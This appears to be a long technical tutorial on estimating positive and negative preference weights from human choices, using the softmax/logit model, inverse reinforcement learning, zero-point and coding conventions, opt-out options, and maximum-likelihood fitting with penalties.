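# Inferring Positive and Negative Preference Weights from Human Choices

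## What it means to infer preference weights from choices

Inferring preference weights means estimating from people's choices how much each kind of outcome matters to them and whether they seek or avoid it. Economists use such estimates to forecast demand for a new railway or the effect of a tax. Machine-learning researchers use them to give a robot or a route planner a goal that nobody has managed to write down by hand. Both groups assume that people tend to pick the option they value most, and work backwards from the choices to the values.

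Suppose a landowner can allow or refuse an access road across her land. The road would help one neighbour, who has no other way to bring in a car, but it would damage three hectares of wetland. If she refuses, it may be because she cares about the wetland, because she dislikes the neighbour, or both.

An *outcome category* is a kind of result that a choice can bring about. In this example, the categories are people helped and hectares damaged. The *feature count*, f, is how much of each outcome category an option contains, so the road has a count of 1 for people helped and 3 for hectares damaged. A *preference weight*, w, is how much one more unit of an outcome category adds to or subtracts from an option's value for the chooser. A *signed weight* can be positive (she seeks the outcome), zero (she ignores it) or negative (she avoids it). The *reference option* is the one whose value the analyst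 sets to zero. Refusing can serve as the reference option because it changes nothing.

The value of an option is then a weighted sum:

u = w · f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

For the road, u = w(help) + 3 × w(damage). If the landowner always takes the option she values more, her refusal means this sum is below zero. Many different weights satisfy that condition. If she puts +2 on help and −1 on damage, the road is worth −1 to her and she refuses for the sake of the wetland. The road is also worth −1 if she puts −1 on help and 0 on damage, but then she refuses out of spite and doesn't care about the wetland.

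Now suppose she allows a different road, which helps one neighbour and damages only one hectare. So w(help) + w(damage) is above zero. The road she refused differs only in damaging two more hectares, so her weight on damage must be negative. Her weight on help must then be positive, or she would have had no reason to allow the less damaging road. Together, the two choices show that she values helping one neighbour more than sparing one hectare and less than sparing three.

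These inferences depend on knowing the *choice set*, the options the person knew of and could have taken. Suppose the landowner's weights are +2 for helping the neighbour and −0.5 per hectare damaged, and she could also have offered a route along an old railway bed, which helps the neighbour and damages nothing. The three-hectare road is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 to her, so she would have preferred it to doing nothing, but she turns it down because the railway bed is worth 2. An observer who doesn't know about the railway bed will wrongly conclude that, to her, three hectares of damage outweigh the neighbour's gain.

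The weighted sum also assumes that the tenth hectare counts exactly as much as the first, and that a hectare counts the same whoever benefits from the road. Abbeel and Ng made the same assumption in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* about an expert whose skill a machine is to learn. Their example was driving, where people balance many aims and find it hard to specify exactly how they trade them off. The linear form reduces that problem to finding a short list of numbers.

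### Where chance comes in

People do not choose this tidily. Offer someone the same two options on different days and the answer may change. Most models therefore predict a probability for each option, and the usual formula is the *softmax rule*, which economists know as the logit:

P(option i) = exp(β·uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·uⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole choice set. The *consistency parameter*, β, measures how reliably the person picks the higher-valued option. The landowner with weights +2 and −1 values the three-hectare road at −1 and refusal at 0. At β = 0 she chooses at random and allows the road half the time. At β = 1 she allows it 27% of the time, and at β = 5 less than 1% of the time. As β grows without limit, her choices approach the perfect consistency assumed in the earlier inequalities. Because β multiplies every weight, doubling all the weights has the same effect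 as doubling β, so choices alone cannot show whether a person cares more or chooses more reliably.

Under this rule, a single refusal no longer excludes any weights. A landowner with weights +2 and −⅓ would value the same road at +1, and at β = 1 she would still refuse it 27% of the time, against 73% for the landowner who values it at −1. One refusal therefore multiplies the odds of the stronger dislike of damage over the weaker one by about 2.7, and three independent refusals multiply them by about 20.

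A known weakness of the softmax rule is that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is in the choice set. If the landowner is indifferent between allowing a road and refusing it, the rule predicts that she refuses half the time. If she is also offered a second road, identical except for the contractor's name, it predicts that she refuses only a third of the time, although nothing that matters to her has changed. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out this kind of problem in 1960, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the 2000 economics prize, *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden*. Later models relax the restriction by letting similar options share unobserved influences.

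Psychologists and economists have explained the apparent randomness of choice differently. The psychologists Louis Thurstone, in 1927, and Duncan Luce, in 1959, built models in which, on the usual psychological reading, individual choice really is probabilistic. The economist Daniel McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the uncertainty to the analyst's incomplete information. In his model, the value of an option has one part that the analyst can model and another that the analyst cannot see, such as a private taste or an unrecorded detail of the option. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences shows that if the unseen parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities take exactly the softmax form. β is then inversely proportional to the spread of the unseen part, so a low β means that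 the analyst is missing a lot, not necessarily that the person is careless.

Machine-learning researchers usually derive the formula differently. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes two equivalent routes. An analyst can look for the most random pattern of behaviour that still matches the averages in the data, or suppose that the person earns a bonus for entropy, that is, for spreading choices over many actions. Other researchers in the field treat the randomness as error by a person who aims for the best option and sometimes misses it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, doubt that the entropy bonus describes people's psychology, since it is unclear why anyone would care how random their own behaviour is. However, they point to one economic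 model that yields the same formula because learning about the options takes effort.

The formula is the same under all these readings, but the resulting advice can differ. Suppose the landowner with weights +2 and −1 allows a three-hectare road. If she knew something the analyst did not, her decision was right by her own standards. If she made a mistake, a recommendation computed from her weights would have served her better than her own decision.

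### From one choice to a sequence

Many choices matter mainly for what they lead to. A driver is taking medicine to one patient at a clinic and comes to a fork:

```
FORK ───► WETLAND ───► CLINIC              0.3 ha damaged
  └─────► RIDGE ─────► BRIDGE ───► CLINIC  nothing damaged
```

The *state* is the driver's situation, here her place on the map. An *action* is what she does there, such as turning towards the ridge. The *reward function* assigns a value to each state or action. With the landowner's weights of +2 and −1, the reward is −0.3 for entering the wetland, +2 for reaching the clinic, and 0 for everything else. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *discount factor*, δ, sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to the same reward now. Much of the literature uses β for the discount factor, which can cause confusion with the consistency parameter.

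At δ = 0.9, the wetland track is worth −0.3 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.5. The dry road takes one more step and is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62, so the driver does better to take the road. At δ = 0.5, the track is worth 0.7 and the road 0.5, so she does better to take the track. Her weights are the same in both cases and only her patience differs, so an observer who misjudged her patience would also misjudge her weight on damage.

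The linear formula carries over to whole paths. The feature count of a path is the sum of what happens along it, with each unit discounted by how late it comes, and the path's value is again w · f. The softmax rule carries over too, except that the value of an action now includes what can follow it:

Q(state, action) = reward now + δ × expected value of the next state

The expectation accounts for actions with uncertain results. For example, the bridge might be closed. At δ = 0.9, the two turns at the fork differ in value by only 0.12, so a driver takes the dry road 53% of the time if β = 1 and 77% of the time if β = 10.

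The weights are useful for predicting what the driver will do when the map changes. On this same map, counting how often she goes each way would be enough to predict her next turn. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has varied it so little that past data give almost no direct evidence of what a cut would do. A team of economists inferred car buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how the same buyers would behave under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. This forecast is reliable only if the inferred preferences stay the same when the tax changes.

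### How the two fields met

The idea of inferring preferences from behaviour is older than any of these formulas. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on what consumers buy, an approach that became known as revealed preference. It was better suited to goods that people buy in varying amounts than to choices between distinct options. McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that in 1971 economists still had no theory for such choices and no statistical tools for forecasting them.

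McFadden's interest began in 1965, when, according to Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden*, a graduate student at Berkeley asked him for help with thesis data on where the California highway department had chosen to put its freeways. He solved the problem in 1968, well after she had finished the thesis. The method got a public test when the San Francisco area was building its rapid transit system, BART. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers before the opening, estimated how they weighed the features of each way of travelling, and predicted 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

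The forecast is a famous success, but McFadden acknowledges in Access Magazine that it was partly luck. The team had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses. Such errors can cancel out in a total, so an accurate forecast is weaker evidence for the individual weights than it seems. The method spread anyway, and McFadden and two colleagues later used a discrete choice model of recreation in Alaska to estimate what the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill had cost the state's residents.

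In 1987 John Rust extended McFadden's model from single choices to sequences, in a study of when a bus company's maintenance chief chose to replace worn engines. Economists call such models *dynamic discrete choice* models. Computer scientists arrived at the same problem separately. Stuart Russell raised it in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), and two years later Andrew Ng and Russell formalised it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) estimates a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Ng and Russell wanted to use IRL to teach machines by demonstration and to work out what natural systems, such as animals, are optimising.

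The overlap became plain once IRL researchers adopted the softmax rule. Rawat and Rust call the version that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010 "nearly isomorphic" to the economists' models. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that the two match in a standard case. Both choosers have the same reward function, discount factor and environment. The economist's chooser also has unseen influences that follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, while the computer scientist's has an entropy bonus with a coefficient of one. Both then follow the same policy and produce the same distribution of paths, so no record of states and actions could reveal which kind of chooser produced it. The fields still differ, mostly in purpose. Economists want to know what people would do under a policy nobody has tried, while IRL researchers mostly want a machine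 that behaves well.

### The questions this leaves

The model does not by itself specify how to estimate the weights, whether from a handful of refusals or from a million car journeys. It also does not determine what a negative weight means. A weight of −1 looks like care for the wetland when it applies to wetland damage and like spite when it applies to a neighbour's gain, but in the formula both are just negative numbers, measured from a reference option that the analyst picked.

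It is also unclear when choices determine the sign of a weight at all. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell treated this as the central difficulty, because many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. These always include the function that gives every outcome a weight of zero, since no option is then better than any other and whatever the person did was optimal.

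## Choosing the outcome categories and the zero point

Before fitting any weights, an analyst has to decide which outcome categories to count, what units to measure them in, and which option to treat as zero. These decisions can turn a positive weight into a negative one without changing any predicted choices, so readers need to know them to interpret a weight's sign.

### What to count

On the Moral Machine website, visitors choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. In each dilemma the car can stay on course or swerve, and each option saves a different mix of characters drawn from twenty kinds, such as girls, old men and female doctors. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues modelled the answers with a weighted sum and the softmax rule in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018). They split the characters into features, so that a female doctor's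 value includes the weights on "female" and "doctor". Weights on these features predicted new answers better than a separate weight for each character did.

The choice of list also affects the signs. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) reports fitted Moral Machine weights of 0.692 for a man and 0.263 for an old man. Both are positive, so saving one more of either makes an option more attractive. If the analyst had instead counted all the men, and separately counted how many of them were old, the weight on a man would still be 0.692, but the weight on "old" would be 0.263 − 0.692 = −0.429. People would still want to save old men, just not as much as younger ones, but someone who saw only the negative weight might think people want old men to die.

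The choice of units affects the size of a weight more than its sign. A weight of −1 per hectare is the same as −0.0001 per square metre, so a small weight may only reflect a small unit. To make sizes comparable, analysts often measure each category in standard deviations. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with votes between pairs of data analyses written by two AI models for the same task. They measured features such as running time and number of figures, took logarithms, and divided the difference between the two analyses by its standard deviation. They did not subtract the mean, so a difference of zero still meant that the two analyses were equal on that feature. The resulting weights show how much a typical difference matters, which depends on how widely the analyses in the data varied.

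### Turning a gain into a loss

Kim and colleagues counted the people each option saves, but they could have counted the people it kills. If a dilemma involves N old men, the two codings are related like this:

w × saved = w × (N − killed) = wN − w × killed

N is the same whether the car swerves or not, so the term wN adds the same amount to both options and cannot affect the choice. A weight of +0.263 per old man saved is therefore the same preference as −0.263 per old man killed.

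Researchers sometimes reverse a category just to make their results easier to read. *Willingness to Pay for Implementation of an Environmentally Friendly Pharmaceutical Policy*, a Finnish survey, reversed the sign of the number of years until the policy would start, so that a positive weight meant people wanted the policy sooner.

Counting both the saved and the killed causes a different problem. The two counts always add up to N, so adding 1 to both weights adds N to each option's total and leaves every choice unchanged. The choices therefore determine only the difference between the weights. Weights of +0.263 for saving and 0 for killing fit the choices exactly as well as +1 for saving and +0.737 for killing, although the second pair makes an old man's death look desirable.

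The same thing happens whenever the categories sum to a fixed total. Suppose people choose between ways of splitting 100 points of public money among schools, roads and parks. Adding 1 to all three weights adds 100 to the value of every split, so the differences between splits stay the same. The analyst therefore has to fix one weight, usually at zero, and each other weight then measures the value of moving a point from the fixed category to that one. If roads are fixed at zero, a negative weight for schools means the person would rather spend a point on roads than on schools, though they may still strongly favour spending on schools.

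The Moral Machine avoids this problem because its dilemmas also vary in how many characters each option saves. If every dilemma set one life against one other, each option would save exactly one character, and we could measure only the differences between characters' weights. If we then set the girl's weight, which is 1.291 in *Scientific Regret Minimization*, to zero, the old man's weight would become −1.03.

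### Three choices of zero

Suppose a council asks the owners of similar fields to accept one of three uses: a footpath (A), allotments (B) or a rifle range (C). The owners choose them with shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Each option contains one unit of one category, so the total is again fixed. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, the difference between two weights is the logarithm of the ratio of their shares:

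w(A) − w(C) = ln(0.60 / 0.10) = 1.79

w(B) − w(C) = ln(0.30 / 0.10) = 1.10

The shares determine these gaps but not where zero lies. An analyst can set C to zero, set A to zero, or centre the weights so that they average zero:

| Zero point | A: footpath | B: allotments | C: rifle range |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0 |
| A | 0 | −0.69 | −1.79 |
| Mean of the three | 0.83 | 0.14 | −0.96 |

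All three rows predict the same shares. With C at zero, the exponentials of the weights are 6, 3 and 1, which give 60%, 30% and 10%. With A at zero, they are 1, 1/2 and 1/6, which give the same shares. But the weight on allotments is positive in two rows and negative in the other. Statistical software has to use some convention to set the zero point. Stata, for instance, estimates one fewer constant than there are options, because only relative differences matter.

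Centring the weights makes at least one of them negative unless they are all equal. Sun and colleagues required the strengths of the 12 AI models they ranked to sum to zero, so some models would have had negative strengths even if users had been delighted with all of them.

Economists call fixing one category at zero *dummy coding* and measuring each category from the mean *effects coding*. *Dummy coding vs effects coding for categorical variables* (Daly, Dekker and Hess, 2016) showed that the two are equivalent and that an analyst can convert weights from one to the other after fitting. But effects coding is easy to misread, because software typically leaves one category out of the results, and that category's weight is minus the sum of the others. If the software leaves out A, the footpath, the results list 0.14 for allotments and −0.96 for the rifle range. A reader who assumes that the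 footpath's weight is zero will rank it below the allotments, although twice as many owners chose it. *Dummy and effects coding variables in discrete choice analysis* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that a sizeable number of published articles have misinterpreted effects-coded results in ways that produce conflicting preference orders. It recommends dummy coding because it is harder to misinterpret.

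The choice of reference can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose hill farmers choose the same three uses with shares of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. Measured against the rifle range, their weight on allotments is 1.39 and the original owners' is 1.10, so the hill farmers seem keener on allotments. Measured against the footpath, the weights are −1.32 and −0.69, so the hill farmers seem less keen. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, found this problem in published political research that asks people to choose between profiles, such as candidates, whose features vary randomly. They recommend reporting how often each group chooses profiles with a given feature. In this example, the hill farmers choose allotments 20% of the time and the original owners 30%.

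### Adding "none of these"

None of these zero points shows whether the owners actually want any of the three uses. To find out, the council has to let them turn all three down. Suppose it does, and the shares become 0.48 for the footpath, 0.24 for allotments, 0.08 for the rifle range and 0.20 for "none of these". With "none" at zero, the weights are:

w(A) = ln(0.48 / 0.20) = 0.88

w(B) = ln(0.24 / 0.20) = 0.18

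w(C) = ln(0.08 / 0.20) = −0.92

Now only the rifle range is worse than an empty field. The gaps between the three uses are the same as before, but zero stands for the empty field, which is not on the list. The rifle range's weight of −0.92 is close to its centred weight of −0.96 only by coincidence, because the centred weight would have been the same even if the owners had preferred all three uses to an empty field.

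Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, borrowed this idea from economics to train a *reward model*, a program that scores answers written by a language model. Reward models usually learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, which leaves the zero level of the score arbitrary for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Rho and Lee let people reject every answer. An answer's score is then the log-odds of choosing it over rejecting everything, and a positive score means the answer is acceptable. However, what counts as acceptable depends on the prompt. Rho and Lee expect people to be stricter about a factual question than about a creative one, so two answers of equal quality could have scores with opposite signs.

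Researchers can also fix the level by asking about answers one at a time. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that knowing how often an answer meets each of two quality thresholds is enough to determine its average score and how much its scores vary.

An opt-out gives a meaningful zero only if the analyst keeps the true proportion of people who took it. Machine-learning researchers often rebalance their data when one response is much more common than another, but Rho and Lee warn against doing that here. If the council's analyst discarded two-thirds of the "none" answers, the rifle range's weight would rise from −0.92 to ln(0.08 / 0.067) = +0.18, making the range seem better than nothing.

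Sometimes nobody opts out. *Combining stated and revealed preferences to define smallholder cattle breeding objectives* describes a survey in northwest Ethiopia in which farmers could answer that their herds needed no genetic improvement. None did, and the researchers dropped the option from the fit. The answers suggest that the farmers preferred every set of options they saw to no change, but we can't calculate by how much, because the logarithm of a zero share is not finite.

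The field example also assumes that "none" takes a fifth of the supporters of each use. In practice, "none" may draw a larger share from some uses than from others, which can change even the order of the options. Suppose 100 landowners must choose between a gravel road and a paved one. Sixty prefer gravel and 40 prefer paving, so paving gets a negative weight of ln(40 / 60) = −0.41. But if the 60 who prefer gravel would rather have no road, then once they can refuse, everyone who still accepts a road chooses the paved one, and paving gets a positive weight. Miller and Ziegler (2024) show in *Preferential abstention in conjoint experiments* that offering abstention can change both the sign and the size of estimated effects. The result depends on how many people would rather abstain than accept an option without the features they want, and on how those people rank the options.

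### When doing nothing has a value of its own

Setting "nothing" to zero is safest when doing nothing leaves every count at zero, but often it doesn't. If the landowner's wetland is drying out and will lose two hectares anyway, refusing the road has a damage count of 2, and a road that brings the total loss to three hectares adds only one hectare to that count.

In the Moral Machine, people die whether the car swerves or stays on course, so Kim and colleagues counted the lives saved under both options and treated neither as zero. Their formula has no term for swerving itself, though people may care about it. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) lists a preference for inaction over action among the nine preferences that the Moral Machine measures. Without a term for swerving, the model can reproduce such a preference only by shifting the weights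 on the characters that staying on course tended to save. Random dilemmas limit this error, because over many dilemmas each kind of character should be on either side about equally often.

The usual remedy is to give doing nothing a constant of its own, γ, on top of the value of its counted outcomes:

u(refuse) = γ + w · f(refuse)

Suppose the landowner has weights of +2 on help and −1 on damage, and puts a value of γ = +1 on leaving things as they are. A road that helps one neighbour and damages one hectare is worth 1 to her, the same as refusing it, so she is indifferent. An analyst who leaves out γ will conclude that she cares equally about one hectare and one neighbour, when she cares twice as much about the neighbour. Putting a constant on every option except refusal is equivalent to including γ. *Lived experience preferences for mental health peer support services* used this approach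 in an Australian survey, with one constant for joining either of two support programmes.

γ is harder to interpret. People may opt out because they are better off that way, but Campbell and Erdem (2018), in *Including opt-out options in discrete choice experiments*, list many other reasons. People may be attached to what they have, prefer the consequences of inaction to those of a wrong action, want to avoid a difficult trade-off, misunderstand the question or protest against it. Campbell and Erdem caution that γ can be hard to interpret as a utility because it combines all of these. Economists who survey customers of regulated companies, such as water suppliers, have the same worry. *Using discrete choice experiments to regulate the provision of water services* notes that people who often choose the current service may be unwilling to weigh the trade-offs at all.

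Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, tested an opt-out with 781 Dutch people with type 2 diabetes. Each person chose between two lifestyle programmes nine times with the option of joining neither and nine times without it. The researchers set every feature of the opt-out to zero or "none", so its meaning was as clear as they could make it. About 21% of people opted out all nine times. People opted out more often if they had less education or if they had the opt-out in the first half of the questionnaire instead of the second. The order of the questions should not change how much anyone wants a lifestyle programme, so the measured zero point depended partly on the questionnaire. Veldwijk and colleagues suggest that people opt out partly to avoid the effort of a hard decision.

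This matters most for weights near zero. If half of the field owners who answered "none" had never considered the three uses, leaving them out would move the rifle range's weight from −0.92 to −0.22. Removing "none" answers is correct only if they don't express a preference, which an analyst can't tell from the answers alone. Campbell and Erdem suggest comparing several models, including one with three groups of people: those who always opt out, those who never consider opting out, and those who weigh every option. For sequences of decisions, setting one action's reward to zero in every state is also an assumption that cannot be proved from the choices, as the econirl software guide *Identification and Anchors* points out.

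### What a negative weight can mean

Suppose an analyst fits a weight of −0.5 to people helped. The landowner may dislike seeing her neighbours gain. She may be glad when they gain, but less glad than she is about the analyst's reference outcome. Or helping them may involve something the analyst didn't count, such as a day of paperwork.

To test for dislike, the analyst can offer the outcome on its own. The landowner only has to tick "yes" or "no" to giving her neighbour access by a route that costs her nothing and damages nothing. If she usually ticks "no", that is good evidence of dislike. Since some people favour whatever happens by default, the analyst should also try a version in which access goes ahead unless she objects. If she allows access in this version but does not approve it in the first, her choices probably reflect reluctance to act rather than dislike of her neighbour's gain.

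The analyst can test whether an outcome is merely liked less than the reference by comparing it with "none" instead. Allotments have a weight of −0.69 against the footpath but +0.18 against "none", so owners like them a little but like the footpath more. The reference has to be "none" because comparisons among the listed uses show only which ones owners prefer. The rifle range has no positive weight against either the footpath or the allotments, but the same would be true of the least popular of three excellent uses. Only the comparison with "none" shows that owners would rather not have the range.

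To find an uncounted cause, the analyst has to vary it separately. Suppose the landowner's true weights are +1 for each neighbour helped and −1.5 for each day of paperwork, and each neighbour always costs her one day. Her choices then determine only the sum, −0.5, and an analyst who counts only neighbours will attribute the whole −0.5 to helping them. At β = 1 she agrees to help 38% of the time. If the council takes over the paperwork, she agrees 73% of the time, and the analyst can see that she was avoiding the work. If she had disliked her neighbour's gain, she would still have agreed less than half the time without the paperwork.

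If the existing data contain enough separate variation, the analyst can fit the suspect category first alone and then together with the other candidates. A weight that shrinks to zero or changes sign in the joint fit probably reflected something else. Sun and colleagues compared separate and joint fits for nine features of AI-written data analyses. Users tended to prefer analyses that had taken longer to run, which is odd if they dislike waiting. Running time kept its positive association with users' choices when the researchers held the other features and the identity of the models fixed, so the association does not seem to arise only because longer runs might produce more figures and tables. It could still reflect something the researchers did not measure, such as more careful reasoning, because a joint fit can only rule out explanations that the analyst included.

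### When the sign depends on the amount

A single weight cannot describe an outcome that is welcome up to a point and a nuisance beyond it. Suppose the value of a footpath to a field's owner depends on the number of daily visitors, f:

u = f − 0.05f²

The value rises until there are 10 visitors a day, then falls, and is back to zero at 20. If the analyst compares a path with no visitors to one with 8, they find that the value rises by 4.8, or +0.6 per visitor. Between 12 and 20 visitors it falls by 4.8, or −0.6 per visitor. Comparing no visitors with 20 gives a weight of zero, which wrongly suggests that the owner does not care about visitors.

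Taking the logarithm of the count doesn't solve this, because each additional unit then has a smaller effect than the one before, but always in the same direction. Adding the square of the count does allow the sign to change. *Valuing Acute Health Risks of Air Pollution in the Jinchuan Mining Area* uses a logarithm for how long an illness lasts and a squared term for how much pollution people think they are exposed to.

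Using a separate weight for each amount is the most flexible solution because it requires no assumption about the shape of the relationship, but it needs more data and makes the results harder to summarise. The Finnish researchers calculated that three levels of cost and three levels of another feature would give four different estimates of what people would pay for that feature, so they used one weight for cost and one for time.

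If people have a target in mind, it may be better to measure each option's distance from it. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) gives the example of someone whose ideal budget splits 100 points 40/30/30 and who must choose between 55/35/10 and 20/15/65. An extra point for the first item is welcome below 40 and unwelcome above it, so no single weight on that item can be right. The analyst also has to decide how to measure distance. Adding up the differences puts 55/35/10 closer to the ideal, at 40 points away compared with 70. But that split gives the third item only a third of its ideal amount, while 20/15/65 gives every item at least half. Whichever measure the analyst chooses, the weight on distance will be negative for anyone who wants to get close to their ideal, so people will differ mainly in where their ideal lies.

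## Fitting weights to one-off choices

After choosing the outcome categories and the zero point, the analyst finds the weights that best explain the choices. The standard method is *maximum likelihood*. For any candidate weights, the softmax rule gives the probability of each answer in the data. If the answers are independent, multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole data set, and the analyst chooses the weights that maximize it.

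Suppose a council asks 200 landowners one question each. A hundred of them consider a harmless road that helps one person, and 73 would rather allow it than do nothing. The other hundred consider a road that helps one person but damages one hectare of wetland, and 38 would allow it. Assume for now that all 200 landowners have the same weights. Doing nothing is worth zero, and the analyst sets β to 1 because choices depend only on β times the weights.

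Under the softmax rule, the value of a road is the logarithm of the odds that a landowner allows it:

w(help) = ln(73 / 27) = 0.99

w(help) + w(damage) = ln(38 / 62) = −0.49

w(damage) = −0.49 − 0.99 = −1.48

These weights reproduce both shares exactly, so no other weights could make the data more probable. To these landowners, avoiding a hectare of damage matters more than helping one person, but not more than helping two.

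### Finding the peak

Real surveys usually have many more kinds of question than weights, so no set of weights reproduces every share and the analyst has to search for the best compromise. For question k, let dₖ be the feature counts of one option minus those of the other. The probability of choosing the first of them is

pₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · dₖ))

Let yₖ be 1 if the person chooses that option and 0 if not. Taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum, the *log-likelihood*, without moving its peak:

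L(w) = Σₖ [yₖ ln pₖ + (1 − yₖ) ln(1 − pₖ)]

A small rise in w · dₖ raises ln pₖ by 1 − pₖ times as much and lowers ln(1 − pₖ) by pₖ times as much. Either way, the effect on L is yₖ − pₖ times the rise. The slope of L, or its *gradient*, is therefore

∇L = Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ) dₖ = Σₖ yₖdₖ − Σₖ pₖdₖ

This is the total of the feature differences that people chose, minus the total that the model predicts. The two totals are equal at the peak.

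The landowners' answers add up to 111 people helped (73 + 38) and 38 hectares damaged. If both weights start at zero, the model predicts that landowners allow every road half the time, which gives 100 people and 50 hectares. The gradient is +11 for help and −12 for damage, so the analyst should raise the weight on help and lower the weight on damage. Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of L, moves the weights to 0.92 and −1.40 in one step and to 0.99 and −1.48 in the next. The search ends there because the model now predicts 111 people and 38 hectares, the same totals as the landowners' answers.

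The search cannot get stuck on a lower peak. If the analyst changes the weights in some direction v, the curvature of L along the way is

−Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)(v · dₖ)²

This is never positive, so L cannot have two peaks with a dip between them. It is zero only if v · dₖ is zero for every question, in which case changing the weights along v makes no difference to any answer. When the feature differences are independent, no such v exists, so L curves downwards in every direction and has at most one peak. If the council had asked only about the damaging road, the answers would have determined only the sum of the two weights, as in the paperwork example, and L would have had a level ridge instead of a peak.

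### How certain the sign is

Another 200 landowners would give slightly different answers, so the weights have a margin of error. The margin is smaller when the peak curves more sharply, because fewer nearby weights fit the answers almost as well. For a single road with n answers and a share p in favour, the variance of the log odds is roughly 1 / (n·p·(1 − p)). That comes to 0.051 for the harmless road and 0.042 for the damaging one. The weight on damage is the difference between the two log odds, and different people answered about each road, so the variances add up to 0.093. The standard error is the square root of that sum, about 0.31, which gives a 95% interval from −2.08 to −0.89.

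Zero lies well outside this interval, so the sign is not due to which landowners happened to answer. The council could not have been so confident with ten landowners per road. If seven had allowed the harmless road and four the damaging one, the weight on damage would have been −1.25, with an interval from −3.10 to +0.60. The best estimate would still be that landowners avoid damage, but the data would also fit indifference to damage or a mild liking for it.

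The calculation is valid only if the answers are independent. If ten landowners had each answered 20 questions, each person's tastes would have affected 20 answers, and the true margin of error would have been wider than the formula gives.

A good way to test the weights is to predict choices of a new kind. A road that helps three people and damages one hectare has a value of 3 × 0.995 − 1.484 = 1.50, so about 82 landowners in 100 should allow it. If the council asks another hundred landowners, anything from about 60 to 93 approvals would be consistent with the model, given the uncertainty in the weights and chance in the new answers. If each extra person helped counted only half as much as the one before, the expected number would be 56, below that range. The test can therefore detect a large departure from the weighted sum, but it would often miss a small one.

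### When the answers are too consistent

If all hundred landowners had allowed the harmless road, no weight on help would fit their answers best. The log-likelihood is −0.67 at a weight of 5 and −0.005 at 10, and it keeps rising towards zero as the weight grows. Statisticians call this *separation*. It occurs whenever some set of weights favours the chosen option in every question, because doubling those weights makes every answer more probable. Fitting software then either fails or stops at a large weight with an enormous standard error.

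Real moral choices can come close to this. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) put 189 people in a virtual car that had to hit one of two groups. When one person stood in one lane and two in the other, only seven drivers hit the two. That gives a weight of −ln(182 / 7) = −3.26 per person hit.

The few drivers who hit the larger group are hard to reconcile with the softmax rule. With six people in one lane and one in the other, the difference is five people instead of one, so the odds against hitting the larger group should be 26⁵, or about 12 million to one. Yet seven drivers again hit the larger group. They may have steered the wrong way or had some other aim, but they can't have been choosing between options of nearly equal value. An analyst who fits one weight to both situations has to shrink it to account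 for those drivers, and so will underestimate how much everyone else cares.

Separation is even more common when an analyst fits one person's answers alone. In another part of the same experiment, drivers could go over a cliff to avoid hitting a group of people. About half were consistently willing to sacrifice themselves. Their answers show that they put more weight on the group than on themselves, but not how much more.

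### What penalties and priors do to signs

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for large weights from the log-likelihood. A *ridge* penalty is (λ/2) × Σw², where λ sets its strength. This is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any answers, that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ. Such an assumption is called a *prior*.

A ridge penalty always gives finite weights, but the penalty may determine their size. If all hundred landowners allow the harmless road, the weight on help is 3.4 under a prior with a standard deviation of 1 and 7.2 under one with a standard deviation of 10. The prior matters much less when the data are informative. A prior with a standard deviation of 1 moves the original weight on damage only from −1.48 to −1.32, but in the survey with ten landowners per road, it moves the weight from −1.25 to −0.58.

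A penalty that pulls weights towards zero can reverse their signs. Suppose 90 landowners in 100 allow the harmless road and 60 allow the damaging one. Without a penalty, the weights are 2.20 for help and −1.79 for damage. The search starts with both weights at zero, where the model predicts that landowners accept 50 hectares of damage. They accepted 60, so the gradient for damage is positive. It becomes negative only once the weight on help has grown enough to account for the damaging roads they accept. A very strong penalty prevents that growth. At λ = 100 the weights are +0.33 and +0.01, which wrongly indic ​ate a slight liking for damage instead of a clear aversion to it.

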